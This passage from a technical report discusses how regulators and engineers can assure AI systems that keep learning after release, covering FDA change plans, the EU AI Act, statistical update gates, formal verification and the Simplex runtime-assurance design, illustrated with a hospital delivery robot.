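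Almarie and colleagues suggest that the guidance was too recent and that manufacturers were unsure how to apply it. The timing supports this for 2024, since the final text appeared only in December and most of that year's devices must have been under review long before. Timing explains the 2025 figure less well. The two counts may have used different methods, so they don't prove a decline, but the final guidance clearly didn't lead to a sharp increase in plans.

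Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without surgery, is one device that has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The developers also checked that the update did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so its plan covers retraining by the manufacturer, not learning in use.

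None of these sources names an authorised device that learns in use. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) put the number of authorised AI devices at over 1,250 and described most of them as using fixed algorithms, which leaves room for exceptions. The counts of devices with plans don't show whether any of those plans permit automatic updates. A manufacturer who claims that the FDA already accepts learning devices should be able to name one and produce its authorisation.

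### The EU AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out that in the United States each sector's agency makes its own rules, while the EU has a general law, the AI Act. The Act applies its strictest requirements, short of a ban, to "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets those requirements.

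Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. But for high-risk systems that continue to learn, a change to the system and its performance doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

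Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to describe in detail any changes determined in advance, along with the technical measures that keep the system in compliance as it changes. These requirements resemble the first two parts of an FDA plan. The Act does not require a separate impact assessment for the changes, although its general duty to manage risks would require some of the same analysis.

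It is hard to say whether a learned change can be determined in advance, because the robot's manufacturer knows the range of speeds the robot can learn for a corridor but not which one it will learn. If the Act required the provider to specify the exact change, the exception would cover nothing a system learned from experience, although legislators wrote it for systems that continue to learn. It makes more sense to read the Act as letting the provider specify a range and a learning process. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of the permitted range must be. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and a provider should check for these before relying on its own reading.

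For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can write the permitted range of changes and approve it without outside review. This gives the provider an incentive to make that range wide. An FDA plan, by contrast, always goes through the agency.

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. In the robot's case, fast driving empties a corridor, which leads the robot to drive faster. To break this loop, the manufacturer could periodically run the robot at its originally approved speed and let it learn about crowding only from those trips. The description of permitted changes should include this measure, because a range of speeds doesn't show why the speeds are changing.

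Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The robot is in the second group. Its manufacturer should check how the requirements for machinery are divided between the amended Act and the Machinery Regulation.

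Medical devices that use AI have to satisfy both the EU AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification", so a change might require a new assessment under one law and not the other. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change plans to the device rules, but only for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it submits its application. That limit is probably unavoidable, because an authority can't approve a change in advance if nobody can describe it.

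### General-purpose models that change after release

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Before releasing such a model, the developer writes a Model Report that explains why its risks are acceptable.

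The developer must update the report if it has reason to think a change has seriously undermined that explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include further training and access to new tools. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months.

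These rules work for a model that gets a few new versions a year, but it is less clear how they apply to one that learns in use. If every significant batch of learning counts as a deliberate change, a developer that released versions every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, might need almost five risk assessments a day. If only the decision to switch on learning counts, one assessment would have to cover versions that don't exist yet. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have no counterpart to Article 43(4), so they set out no way for a developer to get a range of future changes accepted.

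A change plan for such a model would also be hard to write, because the developer would have to limit capabilities rather than a speed, as the robot's manufacturer can. A test of dangerous capabilities applies only to the weights tested. A model that couldn't help plan a cyberattack at release might learn how from thousands of harmless programming sessions.

The Act's computing threshold has a similar problem. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a model used 9 × 10²⁴ before release and then learns from its users at 10²² operations a day (both figures illustrative). If all of this computation counted, the model would pass the threshold after 100 days. But a recital of the Act describes the relevant computation as what went into improving the model "prior to deployment". If the recital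 is read literally, learning after release would never count. The threshold is a rough measure even for fixed models, and applying it to models that keep learning would also require somebody to decide when to stop counting.

### A change plan for the robot

The delivery robot carries samples and medicines but doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so the FDA's rules probably don't apply to it. Its manufacturer can still use the FDA's structure. A short plan might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

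| Question | Content of the plan |
|---|---|
| What may change? | The preferred speed for each corridor and hour, between 0.3 and 1.2 metres per second; the robot's preferences among permitted routes |
| What may not change? | The maximum stopping distance of 1.4 metres; the braking system; the list of restricted wards; the network that detects people; the rule for calling a porter; the reward and the step sizes |
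| Which data may the robot learn from? | Its own trips in this hospital, including aborted ones; corrections from identified staff; scanner data recorded while the calibration check was correct |
| Which tests apply? | Before an update takes effect, software runs it on a fixed set of recorded scenes and compares each protected ability with the approved version; a failed update is deleted and logged |
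| Who signs? | The manufacturer's head of safety, the hospital's safety officer and the independent assessor sign the plan; a named engineer signs the update log every week |
| What if the plan has to change? | Learning stops until all three have signed the new plan |

The stopping distance shows why the wording needs care. If the robot takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a metres per second squared, its stopping distance from speed v is

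d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot stops in 0.6 metres from a speed of 0.7 metres per second, and in 1.3 metres from 1.2 metres per second. A plan that allowed new speeds but banned any change in stopping distance would therefore contradict itself. The manufacturer has to set a maximum stopping distance, here 1.4 metres, and keep the braking rate and reaction time fixed. Even then, that maximum is safe only if the robot can detect obstacles at least 1.4 metres ahead.

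If the assessor accepts the automatic test as approval of each version, the plan would also lower the robot's classification for autonomy in learning from rule-bound to released. The test must then finish within 24 minutes, the average time between updates, or the robot must update less often.

### A plan that permits anything

The manufacturer could instead have written, "The learned components may be retrained on data collected in service to improve performance, subject to internal testing." Almost any update would satisfy that wording. "Learned components" includes the network that detects people, "data collected in service" includes the seventeen entries a visitor made while playing with the screen, and "performance" could mean faster deliveries.

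An assessor can test a plan for this fault by asking the manufacturer to describe plausible updates that the plan would rule out. The more detailed plan above does better, but its speed range would fail this test because the robot can't drive slower than 0.3 or faster than 1.2 metres per second anyway. The range would allow the update that raised the speed in one corridor from 0.7 to 1.2 metres per second during a quiet holiday fortnight. Only the recorded scenes could stop that update, and only if they included that corridor with visitors in it.

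The manufacturer should therefore set a range for each corridor, based on who uses it. The corridor outside the children's ward might get 0.3 to 0.7, and the basement corridor to the laboratory 0.3 to 1.2. This takes more work and makes the robot slower at night, when the children's corridor is empty, but it lets the assessor check each range against the people likely to be there.

### Allowed changes that add up

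Narrower ranges still allow a robot to become very different from the approved one. The obvious next step is to limit each update, for instance to 0.02 metres per second. But if v₀ is the approved speed, vₙ the speed after n updates and δ the largest permitted step, the only guarantee is

|vₙ − v₀| ≤ nδ

Twenty-five updates of 0.02 are enough to go from 0.7 to 1.2, which takes ten hours if every trip uses the same corridor. Limiting the size of each update mostly slows the change, so it helps only if somebody is monitoring the change.

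The remedy is to limit the total distance from the approved version. For the robot, the manufacturer could compare the current speed for every corridor with its approved speed and calculate both the largest difference and the average difference. Suppose the hospital has 40 corridors and the plan allows at most 0.15 for the largest and 0.05 for the average:

| Changes since approval | Largest difference | Average difference | Allowed? |
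|---|---|---|---|
| One corridor 0.50 faster | 0.50 | 0.0125 | No |
| Every corridor 0.14 faster | 0.14 | 0.14 | No |
| Ten corridors 0.10 faster | 0.10 | 0.025 | Yes |

Both measures are needed because the average can hide a single dangerous corridor, while the largest difference can stay small even if the robot has become faster everywhere. Both compare the current speeds with the approved ones instead of adding up every change in between. Otherwise, a speed that moved up and down by 0.02 all week would use up its allowance even if it ended the week where it started.

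With a neural network, the manufacturer should compare the behaviour of the current and approved versions, because the size of a change to the weights doesn't reliably indicate how much the output will change. One practical measure is the biggest difference between the speeds that the two versions choose for the same scene, across a fixed set of recorded scenes. The set has to include rare situations, such as the emergency team with a bed.

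Different kinds of change can also combine. Suppose the robot learns to drive 0.15 faster in the corridor outside the physiotherapy ward, which the limits permit. That corridor may now be the quickest way to the laboratory, so the route model sends 30 trips a day through it instead of five. Patients learning to walk again then meet a faster robot six times as often, although neither change breaks the plan. The FDA wants manufacturers to discuss this kind of interaction in the impact assessment, and the robot's plan should also cap the number of trips through each corridor.

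A distance limit can also block useful changes. If the children's ward moves to a corridor with an approved speed of 1.2, the robot should slow down by far more than 0.15. The manufacturer could allow larger reductions than increases, or leave sudden changes to staff, who can set the speed cap themselves. If the robot keeps reaching the distance limit, conditions have probably changed so much that the approved version no longer fits the hospital, and the manufacturer should apply for approval of a new one.

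Later changes are then measured from the new approval, so the same problem returns over a longer period. Four approvals in a row, each followed by an increase of 0.15, would raise the speed in a corridor from 0.5 to 1.1. US law partly prevents this for medical devices. Most are authorised because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and if that device had a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. However, once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, that version can also be used for comparison. Fibresolve's check on patient groups used the previous version as its baseline, so it could drift in the same way if the developers repeated it over many updates. Each new approval for the robot should therefore start from the original hazards and depend on whether the proposed speeds are safe for the people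 in each corridor, regardless of the speed last approved.

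## Testing an update before it takes effect

Under the robot's change plan, software tests every update on recorded scenes and deletes any update that fails. A test that an update must pass before it can control the robot is called a gate. The strength of the evidence from a gate depends mainly on how many trials it runs. Testing for rare failures takes so many trials that few learning systems could complete them between two updates.

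### Trials without a failure

Suppose a version fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If the manufacturer regards a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more as unsafe, and wants such a version to pass at most 5% of the time, n has to satisfy

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2. The gate therefore needs 2,995 trials, and one failure is enough for rejection. Engineers call this 95% confidence. For small rates the answer is close to 3/p, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials:

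| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 60 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Half a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16 months |

Replaying recorded scenes is much faster than making deliveries. The robot produces a new version every 24 minutes, so a gate that replays 2,995 scenes has about half a second for each.

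The failure rate is an average over the mix of scenes the gate uses. If an emergency team with a bed appears in one trip out of 10,000, a random sample of 2,995 trips has only a 26% chance of including one. This is another reason to count each protected ability separately. The certified version succeeded in all ten emergency scenes, but that only rules out failure rates above 26%.

The trials also have to be independent, and recorded scenes often aren't. If an engineer cuts 2,995 scenes from 100 trips, and the scenes within a trip tend to succeed or fail together, they may amount to little more than 100 independent trials. That would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 3%, but not 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that correlated failures hardly change some reliability claims, but in the worst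 case, ignoring even a slight correlation can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

A strict gate also rejects good versions. A version that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995. If the manufacturer allows one failure, the gate needs about 4,740 trials for the same confidence, but this version's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%. The extra trials are probably worth running, because engineers who see their gate reject good updates every day will be tempted to override it.

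### Road deaths and the restarted count

The best-known use of the zero-failure rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

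That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If they kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, about 5 billion miles of driving gives an even chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion gives an 80% chance. Less severe events take far fewer miles to test, since 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone.

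The calculation assumes that the cars' failure rate stays the same for all 275 million miles. If the manufacturer changes the software every month, the hundred cars drive about 1.8 million miles with each version. That is just enough to test the crash rate, if there are no crashes, but less than 1% of the miles needed to test the death rate.

The manufacturer can't simply add up the months, because the formula (1 − p)^n describes n trials of one version with one value of p. After an update, p has a different value, and the earlier trials don't limit how large it can be. Most updates change p very little, but relying on this requires an additional assumption, and the concern is the update that changes p a lot. Without an argument linking the new version to the old one, the count restarts at zero. Because the robot updates after every delivery, each version gets only one trial in real use.

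Eide and Holt cite a report by Diligent Robotics that its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. If one frozen version had made all of them without a certain kind of failure, the deliveries would rule out a failure rate above 2.4 per million for that version. If the robots had instead updated after every delivery, as the hospital's robot does, each version would have only one delivery as evidence.

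### Many updates, many chances to pass

A gate that passes an unsafe update 5% of the time may sound strict. But if 50 unsafe updates each face it with fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of updates. If 50 updates share a permitted error of 5%, each gets 5%/50 = 0.1%, and the chance that any unsafe update passes is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%. Each gate then needs ln 0.001 / ln 0.999, or 6,905 trials. The manufacturer has to count all the updates because nobody knows in advance which ones are unsafe.

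The number of trials per gate grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. For the robot's 1,800 updates a month, each gate needs about 10,500 trials, three and a half times as many as for a single update. The total is a bigger problem, at almost 19 million trials a month. If the robot instead combined each day's learning into one update and tested it that night, 30 gates of about 6,400 trials each would give the same monthly protection with 192,000 trials in total. The nurse's correction would then not take effect until morning, and rejecting an update would discard a whole day's learning. For most hospitals, the reduction in testing seems worth these drawbacks.

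### Stopping early and spending the error

A gate doesn't have to fix the number of trials beforehand. In a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the software updates a score after each trial and stops once the score is high or low enough. To separate a safe rate of 1 in 10,000 from an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the score is

Λ = P(results so far, if p = 0.0001) / P(results so far, if p = 0.001)

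The score, Λ, starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. The update passes if Λ reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20. An unsafe version has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however often the engineers check the score.

With no failures, the update passes after 3,327 trials, slightly more than under the fixed rule. Each failure adds 2,557 trials instead of ending the test. The method saves trials on bad versions. One that fails in a twentieth of the scenes will usually have its second failure after about 40, and the gate can stop there. If most updates are harmless, as the robot's probably are, the saving is small. The method's main advantage is that engineers can keep testing after a failure, as they like to do anyway, and the test remains valid. If they instead repeat the fixed test once after an update fails it, an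 unsafe version's probability of passing rises from 5% to almost 10%.

A similar idea helps when nobody knows how many updates there will be. The manufacturer can allow the k-th update an error of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many updates there are. The required number of trials grows with each update, from 3,688 at the first gate to about 18,000 at the 1,800th.

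### Using the same scenes again

All these figures are valid only if the new version didn't depend on earlier results from the same test scenes. Under that condition, dividing the error works even if 50 updates share one test set. But when the robot's gate rejects an update, the software deletes it, and the next update starts from the previous version. What the robot learns next therefore depends on whether the gate accepted the last update, and the test scenes gradually become part of the training.

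The number of test scenes needed has an upper limit if the gate returns only "pass" or "fail". Fifty such results can lead the learning down at most 2^50 different paths, and the test set has to be large enough to catch an unsafe version on any of them. Dividing the 5% by 2^50 instead of 50 gives a worst case of about 37,600 scenes. A learner that isn't optimized to beat the gate will rarely need close to that many. The limit no longer applies if engineers look at the failed scenes and adjust the training in response, because the training then draws on far more information about the test set than a pass or fail.

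Using new scenes for every gate would be best, but sixty deliveries a day can't supply thousands of new scenes per update. A workable compromise is to keep a second test set, test the software on it once a quarter, and withhold the results from the learning process. If the robot does much worse on the second set than on the first, it has adapted to the first.

### LEA's 400 hours

The same arithmetic applies to the autonomy scheme LEA, whose limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in the 400 supervised hours a robot needs for level A3. If the expected number of interventions in 400 hours is m, the chance of seeing at most one is

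e^(−m)(1 + m)

which falls to 5% at m = 4.74. A robot with one intervention in 400 hours could therefore have a true rate of up to 1.19 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 0.25, it would need about 1,200 hours without any intervention. The formula also gives the chance that a robot with a known rate meets LEA's condition:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of at most one in 400 hours |
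|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 9% |

A robot with twice the permitted rate qualifies 40% of the time, and one exactly at the limit fails to qualify 25% of the time. LEA's threshold can screen out bad robots, but meeting it doesn't establish that a robot's rate is within the limit. Eide and Holt expect to revise their values as evidence from deployments comes in. The obvious revision would be to raise the required hours to 1,200, but that would take 50 days of round-the-clock supervision for each task and site.

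The calculation also assumes that the robot stayed the same. If it learns after every delivery, the result gives a limit only for the average rate across 3,000 versions, and an unsafe version introduced in the last hour would hardly affect that average.

### Algorithms that may return nothing

There are several ways to need fewer trials. One is to build the gate into the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call such algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Ordinary learning searches for the solution with the best score. A Seldonian algorithm a, given data D, also has to satisfy

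Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and δ is the permitted chance of returning a solution that behaves unacceptably. The user chooses both. A typical algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a promising candidate.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, at confidence 1 − δ.
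4. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old version stays in use.

One way to get the bound in step 3 is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the true average is at most

observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose the robot gets a score from 0 to 1 after each trip for how closely it passed people, and the permitted average is 0.10 (illustrative figures). A candidate averages 0.06 on the held-out trips. With 500 trips and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.115, so there is no update. With 2,000 trips it is 0.087, and the candidate passes.

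The inequality suits everyday behaviour much better than rare disasters. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.001 takes about 1.5 million trials with the inequality, even if none fails, but only 2,995 with the exact zero-failure rule. An assessor should check which bound the supplier used.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The algorithm could change a patient's dosing rule only if the data gave enough confidence that dangerously low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never returned a rule that made low blood sugar more common, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned harmful rules, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar.

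In this experiment, the data came from the old dosing rule, so the algorithm had to evaluate a new rule without trying it. It can do this by giving more weight to recorded days on which the old rule gave the same dose as the new one would have. This works only if the old rule sometimes varied its actions. If the robot drove at 1.2 metres per second on one trip in a hundred under the old rule, and would always do so under the new one, each of those trips counts a hundredfold and the estimate becomes very uncertain.

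An earlier version of the approach covers repeated use. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum performance, and their algorithm returns a policy below it with probability at most δ. They then ran the algorithm repeatedly to collect a series of improvements, and put the chance of ever accepting a policy below the minimum over k rounds at no more than 2δ. After a reader noticed the error, Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the true risk may be lower, but that nobody had shown this, because the rounds share data. Since experts in this kind of guarantee made the mistake, an assessor should look for it in every supplier's file.

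*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out another limitation of Seldonian algorithms, which can provide guarantees for the solutions they return but can't regulate a system that someone else has already trained. The paper also compares these high-probability guarantees with guarantees about the average, which are less conservative but permit occasional violations. High-probability guarantees seem better suited to a robot in a hospital corridor, because a low average doesn't help the person the robot hits. Neither kind of guarantee covers a harm that nobody thought to measure, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own framework.

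### Carrying evidence over from the previous version

The zero-failure rule does not account for anything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update the prior with the test results. When a test has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete distribution.

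Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need for one. The assessor states only what she can defend, and a theorem finds the least favourable prior that fits. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a group that includes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, ask for one main statement: the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. After n trials without a failure, her confidence that the rate is below a less demanding limit p is at least

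θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior puts all the remaining doubt just above p, where failure-free trials are slowest to remove it. Showing that self-driving cars match the human rate of road deaths then requires 69 million miles instead of 275 million, if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people. With only 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. For the robot, a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require 830 trials at 90% prior confidence and about 5,700 at 10%. Any saving comes entirely from the prior, so the assessor has to check the evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest sources such as simulation and a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional means.

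They then extend the method to a change of version. Suppose the old version has completed a trials without failure, and the assessor has confidence φ that the new one is no worse. After b failure-free trials of the new version, her confidence is at least

M(1 − ε)^(a+b) / [M(1 − ε)^(a+b) + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(a+b) + (1 − φ)(1 − q)^a(1 − p)^b]

where M = φ + θ − 1, and q is the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which is almost zero. The last term is the doubt about the update. Because q is so small, trials of the old version don't reduce this doubt, and only trials of the new one do. The table gives the further evidence needed for 95% confidence when the old version has just reached it. The road figures are from Zhao and colleagues, and the robot figures apply their formula.

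| Confidence that the update is no worse (φ) | Further miles, after 69 million | Further robot trials, after 830 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million | 242 |
| 80% | About 170 million | 2,190 |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more evidence than the old one needed from the start. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had 90% prior confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but for the new version she has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse. If she can justify 90% prior confidence in the new version directly, she should use that instead.

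The theorem covers a single change. For a robot that updates sixty times a day, 99% confidence in each update is not enough. The robot makes 230 updates in under four days, and if the doubts about each are independent, the chance that none of them made things worse is less than 10%. At φ = 10%, with θ at 90%, the formula gives no confidence. Carrying evidence over is therefore realistic for quarterly releases, and perhaps for nightly releases that get their own trials, but not for long chains of untested updates.

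Newer work deals mostly with changes in a system's surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer conditions, where difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Their example suggests that a long record may not transfer in full. They leave applying the framework to software updates for future work.

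The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that count failures without giving their type. For the robot, such a log would record stopping for a shadow and not stopping for a patient as the same event. They show that a claim based on coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues that suits a gradual release. A few vehicles run for a limited period, and each safe period justifies a slightly larger or longer one. This limits the risk while there is little evidence, but a continually learning fleet would still need an argument for why the evidence from one period applies to the next period's versions.

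### Reusing a proof

Trials test a sample of the possible inputs, while formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for all of them. For the robot, the property might be that its speed never exceeds 0.6 metres per second when a person is within two metres. A verifier divides the possible sensor readings into boxes, each covering a range of values. For each box it calculates an upper bound on the speed, and if the bound is above 0.6, it splits the box and tries again.

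An update changes the network, so the earlier proof no longer strictly applies, but incremental verification reuses the parts that still hold. Suppose a simple speed model multiplies three readings, each between 0 and 1, by three weights and adds a constant. If an update changes each weight and the constant by at most 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.04. If the output must stay below 0.6, a box (a set of input ranges) with a proven maximum of 0.52 needs no new calculation. A box with a maximum of 0.58 does, but the verifier can start from the old division into boxes instead of searching for one again. If 600 of 10,000 boxes were that close to the limit (illustrative figures), the verifier would need to recheck only 6% of the boxes.

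As with the distance limits in the change plan, the software has to measure the total change since the version it last verified, not just the latest step. The method also requires a property that can be stated exactly and a network small enough to verify. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the computation needed by one well-known verifier grows exponentially with the size of the network. They cite a comparison of verification tools for aircraft collision avoidance in which none was both complete and able to handle large networks.

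Their own approach checks every point on a grid. A large table contains the right collision-avoidance advice for each point, and a neural network learns to reproduce it in less memory. The developers run the network on the entire grid and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. The network gets at least 97% of the entries right, and the horizontal system shrinks almost a thousandfold, including the stored exceptions. After an update, the developers could run the check again and rebuild the list of exceptions, with no statistical error to divide among updates. But this works only if the right answers exist beforehand, and a robot that is learning how busy a new ward is has no such table. Checking the grid points also doesn't prove anything about the readings between them.

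The same idea applies to the whole safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) treats the argument as a tree whose leaves are evidence and assumptions. It proposes writing each leaf as a formula or measurable quantity, so that software can check which ones have become false after a change. If all of them still hold, the update needs no new argument. For the robot, one easily rechecked leaf could be "the stopping distance is at most 1.4 metres". "Staff know how the robot behaves" is much harder to write as a formula, and an update can make it false without changing any measurement.

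### Keeping every update inside a proven range

Instead of checking each version after training, the manufacturer can limit the training so that it can't leave a range it has already proven safe. This is the idea behind certified continual learning. In the earlier example with one weight, task A had the loss (w − 1)². If the manufacturer wants to keep that loss at or below 0.25, w has to stay between 0.5 and 1.5. The software then trains on task B as usual, but after each step it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge:

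w_new = clip(w_old − η∇L_B, 0.5, 1.5)

Training on B pulls w towards −1, but w stops at 0.5, the edge of its allowed range, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. A penalty with λ = 3 also stopped w at 0.5, but unlike the range, it would have let w fall further if the pull from B had been stronger.

If a property holds for every combination of weights in the permitted ranges, and every update ends inside those ranges, then the property holds for every version the system will ever have. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of updates, so there is no error to divide among them. It doesn't depend on the quality of the data either, so even the visitor who enters "1.2" seventeen times can't break it. Engineers relied on the same reasoning when they tested the wheel controller's whole range of gains before release.

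For a neural network, the hard part is proving the property for all permitted weights at once. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take and passes these to the next layer. The ranges widen quickly. If each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of about 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.01 in every input can become 0.1 after one layer and 10 after three. The true uncertainty is usually far smaller, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, so the manufacturer must choose either very narrow weight ranges, which leave little room for learning, or a very small network.

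Each ability protected this way narrows the ranges further. If two abilities require ranges that don't overlap, the system can't have both guarantees. The approach suits a small speed model with a few dozen weights much better than a language model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of large models in general and recommends reserving formal proof for the parts of a system whose correct behaviour someone can specify and independently check.

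### Outside the test, and after it

Every gate tests a version under conditions that somebody chose. Suppose the robot passes 6,905 scenes, all recorded before the hospital replaced its matt floors with polished ones that reflect the laser. The result is still valid for matt floors, but it doesn't show whether the robot is safe on polished ones. Proofs are limited in the same way, since they cover only the readings and rules that the engineers wrote down. Zheng and colleagues add that good results for one model don't establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions change. For example, the speed model could pass every test, but the robot could still be dangerous if an update to the route model sends it among patients who are learning to walk.

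Recorded scenes are also limited because the people in them were reacting to an older version. If the new version brakes later, a visitor might step aside sooner or freeze, and the recording can't show which. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem with a safety monitor in a car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody knows whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of how other people behave.

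An update also changes what the system will learn from next. Suppose an update to the route model makes the robot avoid the corridor outside the children's ward. The update passes the gate easily, because a robot that stays away from children can't hit them. But the robot then records almost no children. Its predictions for that corridor become outdated, and if engineers refresh the test set with recent recordings, scenes with children gradually disappear from the gate too. Months later, building work closes the other route, and the robot returns to the corridor with a version that has passed every test but makes outdated predictions.

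## Limiting the system's actions while it learns

A gate tests a version before the robot uses it, so it can't protect against conditions that nobody tested. Another strategy, which engineers call runtime assurance, is to put a fixed safeguard between the learned parts and the wheels and certify the safeguard. This separate, simpler mechanism monitors the learned parts and overrides them when they would break a safety limit. The learned parts can then change after every delivery without affecting the evidence used to certify the safeguard.

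### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while a system was running. A robot that updates itself sixty times a day also has to make each update safely while running.

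The design has three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. In the robot, these would be the learned speed model, a braking routine, and a short program that reads the laser scanner. Every control cycle works as follows:

1. The speed model proposes a speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be if it followed the proposal for one more cycle and then braked.
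3. If the robot would still stop before the nearest obstacle, the proposal goes to the wheels.
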